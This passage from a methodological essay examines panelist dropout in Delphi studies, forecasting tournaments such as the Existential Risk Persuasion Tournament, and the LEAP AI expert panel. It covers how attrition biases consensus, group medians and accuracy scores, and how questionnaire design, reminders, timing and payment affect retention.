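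A single expert panel is unlikely to be large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between leavers and completers, since 80% power would require about 175 people in each group. Researchers can at least publish the estimated difference with a confidence interval, so that readers can see how little the comparison rules out. With 38 completers and 36 leavers, for example, an observed difference of zero would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.46 to +0.46 standard deviations.

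Combining data from many panels would help more. Chaplin and colleagues published their anonymized answers from both rounds, so anyone could measure how far each leaver's answer was from the group's on each item. If other organizers did the same, researchers might be able to answer the question by pooling a few dozen studies that are too small on their own.

The null results are still some evidence that most dissenters did not leave. The trial-monitoring study checked two separate departures and was the best of the three at detecting differences, so it would probably have detected a loss that large. But all three studies could easily have missed a moderate tendency for dissenters to leave, which could push a borderline statement over a consensus threshold.

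### Clearer differences in who leaves

Studies have found large differences in background between people who leave Delphi panels and people who finish, but these differences don't show whether the two groups think differently. *Building consensus on the core clinical competencies and outcomes* describes a three-round Delphi study about mental health crisis teams for children and adolescents, in which the panel fell from 69 people to 46 and then 43. Of those who started, 26 of 32 young people finished, compared with 6 of 19 clinicians and 1 of 7 researchers. Young people and carers were significantly more likely to stay, and the completers were younger on average than those who left after the first round.

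Young people's share of the panel therefore rose from 46% to 60%, while clinicians' share fell from 28% to 14%. If the two groups rate competencies differently, the final result moved toward the young people's view even if nobody left because of an opinion. Comparing leavers and completers within each group would miss this shift, so organizers also need to check how the mix of groups changed.

The same pattern appeared in a study of technology for monitoring patients at home. According to *Developing a Core Outcome Set for the Evaluation of Remote Patient Monitoring*, 137 of 171 people (80%) finished all three rounds. The completion rate was 97% among patients, 56% among health care providers and 50% among insurers, of whom only four remained.

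Patients may stay because the subject affects them personally. In *What should be discussed when considering an induction of labour?*, a British study of what pregnant women should know before doctors start labor artificially, half of the parents dropped out between rounds, compared with 60% of the professionals. Of the professionals who responded again, 65% were also parents, up from half in the first round. The researchers suggest that parents may feel most strongly about the subject and that professionals have more competing demands.

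If strong feelings keep people in a panel, it is harder to argue that dissenters leave, because a person can disagree with the group and still care intensely about the subject.

Attrition can also vary by language. *A Delphi process to build consensus*, about emergency care for mothers and newborns, offered the survey in three languages, but attrition was still highest among the French and Spanish participants. Translating a questionnaire evidently isn't enough to keep people, though it is hard to tell whether these participants left because of the language, the workload or something else.

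Some researchers check only background characteristics, as in the coding-assistant study. *Perceptions of mental health stigma toward diagnostic labels* (2026) reports a panel that shrank from 48 people to 26, with no significant differences between leavers and completers in sex, age or education. The study was about how stigmatizing people find various psychiatric labels, so the most important comparison would have been between the two groups' ratings of those labels.

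Aboud and colleagues likewise compared their 107 completers and 13 leavers only by profession, region and experience. The leavers averaged 14.2 years of experience and the completers 18.7, a gap the researchers consider unlikely to have affected the consensus.

### The reasons leavers give

When asked why they left, people usually say they had no time. Of the nine experts who left Aboud and colleagues' study before the second round, five cited time, three personal reasons and one a lack of interest. Workload and conflicting priorities were the main reasons in *Topics for implementation research*, a Dutch study that kept 22 of its 26 participants. Outside health care, experts consulted for *Wildlife management and conservation in South Africa* also named time constraints among their main reasons for skipping parts of the exercise.

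In *An International Competency Framework for High-Quality Workforce Development in Integrated Care (IC)*, 63 people started the first questionnaire, but the researchers analyzed only the 21 who completed it. The panel later fell from 21 to 13, for reasons that included workload and illness during the COVID-19 pandemic. At least some of the 42 people who didn't complete the first questionnaire left partial answers, which would have been worth comparing with the answers of those who did.

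The most detailed account comes from Niederberger and colleagues, who received survey responses from 156 completers and 23 dropouts of a three-round Delphi study about the terminology of childhood language disorders. Lack of time was again the most common reason for stopping. Compared with dropouts, completers felt that the study had taken less of their time, found the questionnaire easier to handle and paid more attention to the feedback.

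That result is strange if time is measured only in hours, because completers had filled in more questionnaires. It makes more sense if people who find an exercise clumsy or pointless also feel that it takes a long time. "I was too busy" is polite, often true and unlikely to start an argument, so it may hide a good deal of irritation with the questions or the other panelists, though stated reasons alone can't show how much.

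Surveys of people who left Delphi studies also suffer from nonresponse. Niederberger and colleagues' survey had a 40% response rate, and the people angriest with a study are presumably among the least likely to respond. Feedback from people who stayed is even less informative about leaving, but it can reveal irritations. Twenty-three panelists commented at the end of a study described in *Resolving Challenges in HIV Cure–Related Research*. Most were positive, but some complained about the survey's length, and some hadn't known they could pause it and come back later.

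An experiment by Belton and colleagues comes closer to testing whether disagreement itself discourages people from continuing. They gave 252 people recruited online ten short-term forecasting questions, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. After answering, each person saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons. Two-thirds of those answers always contradicted their own, so everyone was in the minority on every question.

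The participants didn't seem to find this especially taxing. Their median score on a standard workload scale was 53 out of 100, close to typical for computer tasks (54). Workload was somewhat higher in the largest groups when the other answers came with more varied reasons. However, the experiment had no comparison group of people in the majority, and participants did everything in one sitting. Being outnumbered by strangers for one sitting is also much less discouraging than learning that most of one's field disagrees and then having to spend another two hours on the exercise the next month.

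### From health care to AI panels

Most of this evidence comes from health care, where Delphi studies are common and organizers routinely check for attrition bias. Some of it should apply to AI panels, since AI experts are also busy and probably don't stay in studies at much higher rates than medical experts. Some groups will probably also drop out more than others, so a panel could lose nearly all of its lab employees, for example, without the overall retention rate showing it.

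The null results on opinions are a weaker guide. Health panels mostly rate how important something is on a short scale, and often most of the panel agrees from the start. A panelist who gives a 6 where the group gives an 8 hasn't got much to be upset about. AI experts may give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, and some of them think that their colleagues are being reckless or hysterical. Disagreement on that scale could produce more selective dropout than anything in the clinical trials study. It could also make people stay and fight. (Tournaments are a separate case, because they reward dissenters who turn out to be right.)

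Time pressure may also work differently. Whitham and colleagues told participants that each round would take 15 minutes. A serious set of AI forecasts can take hours, so more people will run out of time, and in this field being short of time may be connected to what someone believes. A researcher who expects AI to transform the world within three years has good reason to be careful with her time, while one who thinks the whole subject is overblown might lose interest in the questionnaire. They could honestly say they left because they were too busy or bored, and the organizers would have lost people from both ends of the distribution without anyone mentioning disagreement. This is speculation, but organizers can check it easily by using the first-round answers they already have to measure how far each leaver's forecast was from the median for their profession. For small probabilities, they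 should measure the distance on a logarithmic scale.

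## Who leaves forecasting tournaments and standing AI panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction. About a third of them dropped out, including roughly half of the experts. The tournament is a natural place to look at whether strong disagreement about AI drives people out of panels.

### The persuasion tournament lost half its experts

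The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of only experts or only superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after talking. In the third stage, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the debate started again. In the fourth, participants considered arguments from outside their merged team and submitted final forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

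The dropout rates come from a commenter in the forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, who gives them as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. To work out what this did to the panel, one needs the group sizes, and the institute's own posts disagree about them. Two give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while a third swaps the numbers. It also matters whether 89 and 80 count the people who started or the people who finished:

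| Assumption | Experts at the start | Experts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started | 80 of 169 (47%) | 39 of 111 (35%) |
| 89 superforecasters and 80 experts finished | 163 of 273 (60%) | 80 of 169 (47%) |

The first row is almost certainly right. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament and 73 completed another one afterward. That is a loss of 18%, close to the commenter's 19%. The organizers also selected 80 experts to take part, so 80 can't be the number who remained after half had gone. (With the swapped group sizes, the experts' share would have fallen from 53% to 40%.)

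The survey counts also support the commenter's figure for experts, at least in biorisk, where seven of the 14 experts who completed the first survey completed the second.

Neither rate is broken down by the stage at which people left, which matters a lot in this tournament because experts and superforecasters didn't meet until the third stage. An expert who quit just before the end had heard most of the superforecasters' arguments and could have left in reaction to the debate between the groups. An expert who quit in July might never have read any of those arguments, in which case the debate couldn't have been the reason.

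Some participants also skipped questions without dropping out. Williams notes that 11 of the 14 questions on biological risk were optional. A question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists drew forecasts from only 12 to 15 experts, five of them specialists in the field.

### Heavy dropout without agreement

The tournament ended in disagreement, which suggests that dropout did not mainly remove dissenters, since that should have produced a misleading consensus. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, and the two groups were furthest apart on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had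 incentives to share their best arguments.

This doesn't rule out dropout as a cause, because a view that is unusual in one group can be common in another. An expert who thinks AI risk is tiny disagrees with most other experts but agrees with many superforecasters. If that expert leaves, the remaining experts agree more with each other and the gap between the two groups grows.

Dropout could even hide real persuasion. Suppose five experts start with estimates of 1, 2, 4, 10 and 20%, so their median is 4%. The debate convinces all five to halve their estimates, but the two lowest forecasters leave before recording the change. The remaining three submit 2, 5 and 10%, and the reported median rises to 5%. A reader would conclude that the debate had not moved the experts toward the skeptics, even though all five had halved their estimates.

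Carrying old forecasts forward also makes experts look less willing to change their minds than they are. If the organizers keep the first-stage forecasts of everyone who leaves, and half of the experts leave, half of the experts' forecasts cannot change, whatever the other half learn. Dropping those forecasts risks the error in the five-person example. Organizers can avoid both errors by tracking only the people who forecast at both the start and the end.

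The institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants. Dropout can't easily explain this, since they were still there. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people searched for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced little risk of being embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

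The institute didn't want participants to discuss how a pathogen could cause a catastrophe, for fear of spreading dangerous information, so it asked about this in the surveys before and after the tournament. Some answers changed between the surveys. The institute also looked at only the people who completed both surveys, which most of the Delphi studies did not do. Williams reports that the changes she lists still appear in this group, so dropout did not create them.

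However, that check can't recover the opinions of the people who left. The biorisk experts' final estimate of the chance of extinction from a pathogen by 2100 was 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. The higher figure came from seven people, and the seven others who had answered the first survey might have given a quite different one. The number of superforecasters in the second survey is also slightly uncertain, since the same post gives it as 73 in one place and 77 in another.

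The uneven losses would have distorted the results more if the organizers had pooled everyone's forecasts. Suppose every expert had given the domain experts' median of 6% for extinction, and every superforecaster 1%. As the experts' share of the panel fell from 47% to 35%, the average would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.8% without anyone changing their forecast. The institute avoided this problem by publishing separate medians for each group, but those medians could still be affected by who left within each group.

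### When people stay but stop arguing

Attrition can also take the form of declining effort, which some participants partly blame for the lack of agreement. One recalled in the forum discussion that experts and superforecasters began talking to each other only after months of work, when effort had declined and forum activity was not required, as it had been in the first team stage. The same participant later added that other reasons were stronger, including a tendency for experts to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them.

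Another participant described how this happens. One initial forecast about a pandemic took around 90 minutes, a pace at which 20 questions would take 30 hours. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the reasoning and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes seemed hasty and were hard work to read. The team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous usernames, and the participant never felt much connection with any of them. The participant thought teams of three to five might have been more engaging.

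One participant who quit published an account of leaving, apparently about the same tournament. This participant answered every question in the first stage but lost interest in the second because nobody on the team, including the participant, started a discussion. The participant was skeptical of existential risk, found it tedious to reword the same skepticism for one question after another, and compared the exercise to a push poll, a survey meant to persuade the people who take it. The account is about the closest available to a dissenter's explanation for leaving, but it is limited evidence because the participant also admitted to doubting forecasting tournaments from the start and to being neither an expert nor a superforecaster.

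Participants' accounts differ on whether the discussions declined. One thought that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, while a superforecaster wrote that the arguments had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages dragged on for nearly three months. Their teams may have differed. Another participant estimated that only about a third of one group took part in the discussion.

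The superforecaster's account suggests that the deadlock could have caused the low effort, rather than the reverse, because people may have stopped arguing when nobody was changing their mind. Counting posts wouldn't settle this, since both explanations predict a quiet forum. Showing that people who posted more also revised their forecasts more wouldn't settle it either, since open-minded people might do both.

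The organizers of a future tournament could test whether lack of effort kept the two sides apart by randomly assigning some teams to meet the other side in the first month and others in the third, or by requiring weekly replies in half of the merged teams. If it did, the early or more active teams should end up closer to agreement. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which makes a large effect less likely, but they may have received few replies.

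To track declining effort, an organizer needs measures beyond the retention rate, such as log-ins, replies, revised forecasts and time spent reading other people's arguments, each recorded separately for every stage.

### Were the remaining experts unusual?

A commenter in the same forum discussion proposed that personality might explain part of the gap between the groups. Spending dozens of hours on a forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd choice for a busy expert, and the commenter took the 51% dropout rate as a sign that many experts had second thoughts. The experts who took part anyway might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, including the belief that AI could kill everyone this century.

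This hypothesis combines selection in who signed up with selection in who stayed. If openness affected only who signed up, the experts were unusual from the start and the dropout rate is irrelevant. If it also affected who stayed, the expert group should have become more open, and probably more worried, over the months.

The commenter suggested giving everyone a personality test and comparing openness between experts and superforecasters, and between the people most and least concerned about AI. Another suggestion was to recruit academics and doctoral students in unrelated fields, because they are as busy as the experts and would find it just as strange to take part. If those recruits also gave high estimates of risk, willingness to join would seem to partly explain the experts' high estimates.

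Neither test isolates the effect of leaving. To do that, the organizers would have to compare the roughly 41 experts who left with the 39 who stayed, using personality tests taken before the first stage and first-stage forecasts. They already have the forecasts, so they could compare those now. With groups of this size, a t-test would have 80% power only for differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or more, so a null result would again not rule out a moderate difference.

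Attrition could have made the remaining experts unusual in their ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to existential risk. About 42% of the experts, or around 34 of 80, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If none of those 34 had dropped out, they would have made up 87% of the final 39 experts. If they had left at the same rate as everyone else, their share would have stayed at 42%. An organizer could report the actual share in one line of a table.

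The low dropout rate among superforecasters can also be explained by how they were selected. Williams writes that the tournament's superforecasters either held that label in a 2015 study or had been top performers in later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. It is hard to finish at the top of a long tournament without staying in it, so most people likely to quit had been screened out before recruitment. The experts had not been selected this way. The difference between the superforecasters' 19% dropout rate and the experts' 51% is therefore weak evidence about which group found this tournament more annoying or more threatening to its beliefs.

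### What leaving does to accuracy scores

Tournaments on short-range questions have an advantage over estimates of extinction risk because organizers eventually learn who was right. Dropout can still distort their results, mostly by changing whose forecasts the organizers score.

The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community in the early 2010s, tested whether training in probability and working in teams improved accuracy. It also grouped the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams, and these forecasters became known as superforecasters. Training, teamwork and membership in the elite teams were all associated with better forecasts. Random assignment makes experimental groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if people leave them for different reasons.

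A training course that teaches nothing can appear to improve forecasts if careless forecasters drop out of it. In a hypothetical example, an organizer assigns 100 people to take such a course and 100 to skip it. Half of each group are careful forecasters with an average Brier score of 0.15, and half are careless ones who average 0.25. (The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better.) Thirty careless people quit the course because it is boring, while nobody leaves the other group. The remaining trained forecasters then average 0.179 and the untrained ones 0.200. The trained group's error is 11% lower only because careless forecasters quit.

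Equal dropout rates across experimental conditions wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison, because training might drive out careless people while team meetings drive out careful ones who dislike meetings. Organizers should report dropout for each condition, along with the earlier accuracy of the people who left. They could measure everyone's baseline accuracy with a short set of forecasting questions before the training begins.

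Organizers sometimes remove participants themselves. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a forecasting season with 547 paid participants, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. A recruitment firm accepted only people who had already taken part in longitudinal studies, and partway through the season it removed users who wrote low-quality justifications. Each weekly session required at least five forecasts, including three updates to earlier forecasts where possible.

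Selecting people with a record of taking part in long studies and removing those whose explanations look poor are sensible filters for a tournament, but the results then show only how accurate the remaining people are. Someone who copied the recruitment without the filters should expect worse forecasts. Removing people for poor explanations is still safer than removing those with the worst scores, which would improve the crowd's record even if the bad scores were due to luck.

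The scoring method can also make people who leave look less accurate than they are. The organizers of that season used mean daily Brier scores, which average a forecast's error over the days a question is open. Suppose two people give an event a 60% chance on the first day of a 100-day question. One then quits, and the organizers leave the forecast standing. The other stays and, after some news halfway through, raises the forecast to 95%. If the event happens, the person who quit averages 0.160 and the one who stayed averages 0.081. The leaver's error is about twice as large, even though both showed the same judgment while both were present. Scoring each person only up to the day they stopped would remove this difference, as long as they are compared with everyone else's scores on the same days.

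Evidence from a long-running panel of economic forecasters suggests that leavers are somewhat less accurate, though not on every measure. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, compared people who joined or left the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with its regulars. Leavers made worse point forecasts of GDP growth. Their probability forecasts were worse for inflation but not for GDP growth. When Clements allowed individual forecasters to differ in their usual accuracy, some of the differences disappeared, including the one in leavers' inflation probabilities.

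Newcomers also gave less accurate probabilities for different inflation rates, especially when the analysis assumed that they need time to learn. Replacing panelists who leave can therefore keep a panel's size constant but temporarily lower its accuracy. The difference might be larger, smaller or reversed on AI panels. Economists' views of inflation probably affect whether they leave a survey less than AI researchers' views of AI might affect whether they leave a panel.

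The persuasion tournament now has a few dozen resolved questions. Its participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress, and language models did much better than they expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, so any comparison of the groups' accuracy depends on whether the scores include the people who dropped out. Scoring everyone's first-stage forecasts, and then the first and last forecasts of those who finished, would show whether accuracy changed because participants learned or because some of them left.

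### A monthly panel with changing attendance

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a different attendance problem, because its members face a new questionnaire every month. The organizers began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the turnout for the survey that ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025:

| Group | Panel | Answered the second wave | Turnout |
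|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | 277 | 82% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Public | about 1,400 | 1,022 | about 73% |

The superforecasters again took part most reliably. The 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Publishing the professions is good practice because attendance could easily vary with the topic, and an economist might take part in one wave but skip another. The second wave was about science and medicine, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a fourth wave on AI research and development, company valuations, hiring and large data centers.

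Which experts answer affects the results, because the experts disagree a lot. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. If the experts mostly agreed, losing any 60 of them would not change the results much.

Turnout alone can't show how stable the panel is. Two waves with 277 respondents each might include the same experts. But 62 experts missed the second wave, and if a different 62 missed the third, only 215 would have answered both. Tracking membership requires the number of experts who answered each pair of waves and the number of newcomers, as well as the total for each wave.

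Economists who study forecasting panels have dealt with changing membership for years. In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warn that a series of averages from a changing panel mixes changes in expectations with changes in who answered. They prefer to track individual forecasters, and they recommend taking any averages from a group whose membership stays fixed.

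The Forecasting Research Institute followed this advice when it first repeated a question. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists gave probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. The institute's researchers compared the average levels among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves.

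The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Each group's two averages cover the same people, so changes in who responded can't explain the increases. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%.

Other figures from the same wave don't track a fixed group of people. The headline probabilities for each level, such as the experts' 35% for Level 8, describe the respondents to the later wave. The median expert's date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (among futures in which it arrives this century) has no earlier figure to compare it with, because the technology-scale question was the first one the panel had repeated. Comparing that date with one from another survey would mean comparing different people's answers to different questions.

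The 264 people who answered both the first and eighth waves make up 66% of the 399 experts and superforecasters, but the other third may not all have quit within nine months. In the second wave, 84% of the 399 took part. If turnout was the same in the first and eighth waves, and people missed waves independently of one another and of their own past attendance, about 281 would have answered both even if nobody had quit for good. That is only slightly more than the actual 264. The same busy people probably miss wave after wave, which would raise the expected overlap and leave more room for permanent departures, but occasional absence could still account for much of the gap between 264 and 399.

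A fixed group can also be defined too strictly. If the institute had compared only people who answered all eight waves, independent absences at that rate would have cut the group to about 99. For a comparison of two waves, it makes more sense to require answers to only those two.

The matched comparison can't show how the missing third would have changed their answers. If a third of the experts were missing, their average would have to have fallen by about 0.4 of a level to cancel out the others' rise of 0.2. A drop that large is unlikely, so the full group's average probably did change, though it may well have risen by less than 0.2. Of the individual participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

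Being in the panel may also have changed the views of the people who answered both waves. Someone who answers questions about AI every month has a reason to follow the news and think about what it implies. If staying in the panel makes people take AI more seriously, the 264 could have changed their views more than similar people who left, even if the two groups agreed at the start. The institute could roughly check this by asking a few former panelists the repeated question again.

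As the panel's short-range questions resolve, the organizers can compare the accuracy of people who still answer with that of people who have stopped. One question is weak evidence of skill, because the people most optimistic or most pessimistic about AI may score best on it regardless of skill. A few dozen questions with mixed outcomes could show whether the panel is losing its better or worse forecasters.

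## Keeping panelists through the last round

Organizers decide how much work to ask of panelists, how often to ask for it and what to give in return, though they can't stop an expert from changing jobs. They make most of these decisions before the first round. Researchers have run useful experiments on what keeps online workers and members of the public in a study, but few on senior experts, so anyone running an AI panel has to guess how well the existing results apply to their panelists.

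### Telling recruits how long it will take

The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament advertised for participants who could commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, or 36 to 48 hours in all. Stating such a large commitment in advance lets busy experts decline before they have submitted anything, while the organizers can still look for someone else.

Organizers can underestimate how long a survey will take. Murphy and colleagues tell LEAP's panelists to expect each survey to take 30 to 40 minutes. In the first three waves, the median expert took 44 minutes and the median superforecaster took 90. These figures exclude time spent away from the survey page, even to look something up. It would be safer to time a few pilot testers and quote the slower times.

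Full disclosure means fewer people join, and the retention rate doesn't count those who decline. *Targeting Incentives in Mature Probability-based Online Panels* (Lipps, Felder and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swiss election panel that asked its members, after three waves in 2019, whether they would answer yearly surveys until 2023. Of the 5,125 people who had answered the third wave, 3,030 agreed. In the next wave, 2,499 people gave valid responses, which was 85% of the 2,955 who were still active but 49% of everyone who had answered the third wave.

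AI panels can also lose many people at this stage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. The researchers invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. About a fifth of the panel dropped out later, so the study missed far more opinions from people who never joined than from people who left.

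It is still better to tell people the full commitment. Someone who drops out after Round 1 has already influenced the feedback and taken a place that another expert might have kept. But organizers should record the professions of people who decline, and shouldn't present a high retention rate as proof of a representative panel.

### Shortening the questionnaire

The AI risk Delphi covered 24 risks. For each, panelists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in each of two scenarios. They also rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industry sectors, and the responsibility of the same seven kinds of actor. That makes 38 entries per risk, or 912 for the full list, not counting any written explanations.

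Saeri and colleagues asked panelists for these ratings only for risks in fields they said they knew. The average panelist claimed about 8.4 of the 24, which reduced the work to roughly 320 entries. Everyone also chose up to three top concerns from the full list. The researchers didn't ask for a complete ranking because it would have been tiring and unreliable near the bottom.

The drawback is that some risks have only a small group of experts. There were 163 experts on AI's lack of transparency but only 34 on environmental harm, and if a fifth of those 34 leave, 27 remain. The researchers also warn that people may be especially worried about risks in their own field. Panelists who notice that each extra field adds 38 entries also have a reason to claim fewer fields.

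Random assignment avoids these problems. In *ForecastBench* (2024), a project that compares forecasts by people and language models, each member of the public answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. The resulting gaps make the results less precise but don't bias them. Random assignment makes poor use of an expert panel's knowledge, though, because a biosecurity researcher may draw questions about chip exports. One compromise is to give panelists the questions in their own field plus a few random ones, which would also show whether specialists are more worried than outsiders.

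Organizers can save panelists some research by supplying background figures, as LEAP does, but any error in those figures then reaches the whole panel. LEAP took its 2% baseline for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI from an early version of a paper. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of 4.1%. The low baseline may have lowered forecasts across the panel.

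In later rounds of the AI risk Delphi, the questionnaire came pre-filled with each panelist's earlier answers, so panelists only had to edit the ones they wanted to change. Since there were hundreds of entries, this may have helped some panelists finish. But it also made changing nothing the easiest way to finish, and some may have just scrolled to the end, which would raise the retention rate and make the panel's opinion look stable.

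A "keep" button beside each answer would help a little, though it would add one click per item. Organizers could also test the effect of pre-filling the boxes by leaving them empty for a random half of the panel, with the old answers shown alongside, and checking whether that half revises more.

### How long to wait between rounds

*Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* reports a five-session experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. The researchers varied the gap between sessions (one, two or four weeks) and, independently, the pay (£6 an hour, £9 an hour, or £9 an hour plus a completion bonus). With one-week gaps, 80% of people completed all five sessions, compared with 50% for four-week gaps. Pay had no significant effect on retention.

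This is weaker evidence for short gaps than it seems, because five weekly sessions take four weeks from first to last, while five sessions at four-week intervals take 16. The second group had four times as long to lose interest or forget about the study. If 80% of a group remain after four weeks and people keep leaving at the same weekly rate, 41% remain after 16 weeks (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The group with four-week gaps did slightly better than that, so people may leave at a fairly steady weekly rate however often the researchers contact them.

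If so, shorter gaps between rounds would help a Delphi study, which can finish sooner, but not a panel like LEAP, which has to last three years whatever its schedule. Switching LEAP from monthly to weekly surveys would roughly quadruple panelists' work without shortening their commitment.

Gaps can also be too short. An expert at a conference may miss a one-week round. In the cancer surveys, the most common reason people gave for changing a score was having had time to reflect. Organizers also need time to summarize the panelists' comments. Saeri and colleagues ran their rounds in September, October and November 2025, and gave panelists AI-generated summaries along with the full comments. Such summaries could cut weeks of preparation to days, although someone should check that they haven't left out a minority argument. Speeding up the feedback is better than giving panelists less time to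 answer.

### Reminders

Reminders cost almost nothing to send, and some people answer only after getting them. The Swiss panel classed 592 members as unlikely to respond. Of these, 536 had little interest in politics, and the other 56 had consistently answered only after a second reminder. The panel would presumably have lost many of those 56 without that reminder.

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers forecast the results of social science studies. A dashboard shows panelists how many surveys they have completed, and those about to miss their target get an email, according to the platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*.

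Organizers can't determine from any of this how many reminders to send. A fourth email to a senior researcher may get one more answer but make that person less willing to join the next study. Reminders can also skew a panel if organizers write personal notes to people they know and send form letters to everyone else, since the people they know may share their views. Organizers can avoid this by sending everyone the same messages, with an easy way to quit.

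Organizers should also keep interim results out of reminders to panelists. A dissenter who reads that the panel is close to consensus may conclude that her answer no longer matters.

The number of LEAP experts completing a survey fell much more between the first and second waves than between the second and third. If organizers have time for phone calls or other extra effort, it is probably best used between the first two rounds.

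### What payment buys

Forecasting exercises differ in how much they pay and in what people have to do to be paid. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes the terms of the Good Judgment Project. Another study for IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid by the hour.

| Exercise | Payment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as advertised | $2,000 to $10,000 | Depends on engagement and accuracy |
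| LEAP, experts | $166.67 per survey, up to about $2,000 a year | Each completed survey |
| LEAP, superforecasters | $83.33 per survey, up to about $1,000 a year | Each completed survey |
| *ForecastBench*, superforecasters | $1,000, plus accuracy bonuses | Taking part in the individual and group stages |
| Good Judgment Project | $150 | Minimum participation, regardless of accuracy |
| Social Science Prediction Platform | $200 per six months | Forecasts for 80% of the projects posted |
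| Hourly IARPA study | $8 to $10 an hour | Time worked |

Higher pay doesn't obviously go with higher retention. The persuasion tournament's advertised minimum pay works out to between $42 and $56 an hour for 36 to 48 hours of work, but half of the experts left. At the median completion times, LEAP's experts earn about $227 an hour and its superforecasters about $56, though the real rates are lower because the timer didn't count research on other pages. Yet the superforecasters miss fewer surveys. Superforecasters had already shown that they stick with long tournaments, so this doesn't mean that money drives experts away, but it does suggest that pay is only one of several reasons to stay. One participant in the persuasion tournament, who sometimes found it a drag, stayed because they had made a commitment, believed in the value of forecasting and wanted the money.

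The conditions for payment may matter as much as the amount. If the Social Science Prediction Platform posts 20 projects in six months, a panelist has to complete 16 to receive the $200 payment, and further forecasts add nothing to it. Panelists who have skipped five have no financial reason to do any more that semester, and they have also lost their chance at the $300 bonus for people who complete a full year and finish in the top half for accuracy. Payment by the hour or by the survey has no such threshold, so someone who misses a month has as much reason to return as before. But a panelist who is close to the threshold has a much stronger reason to do one more survey than anyone paid by the hour.

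One experiment did find that pay affects retention. Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, hired 359 people in the United States through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. The workers filled in a half-hour questionnaire and got an invitation six weeks later to fill it in again. The first payment was $0.50, $1 or $2. The second was the same amount, twice as much or four times as much, and workers knew both amounts from the start. Overall, 151 people (42%) returned, but the rate varied widely with pay:

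| First payment | Returned for the same amount | Returned for double | Returned for four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| $1 | 35% | 38% | 55% |
| $2 | 45% | 43% | 70% |

Across the three starting amounts, about 33% of people returned for the same pay, 35% for double and 58% for four times as much. With only about 40 people in each cell, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Pay did not substantially affect the quality of the work.

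The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different ranges of pay. On Prolific, the higher hourly rate was one and a half times the lower one. In Auer and colleagues' experiment, pay ranged from $1.11 to $10.27 an hour across groups, a roughly ninefold difference. Pay could matter a lot when it is very low but very little once it is reasonable.

Some of the effect Auer and colleagues found may also come from differences in who joined. They posted the nine versions one after another, and workers saw the pay before accepting. Regardless of the second payment, people who accept 50 cents for a half-hour task may be less likely to return than people who hold out for $2.

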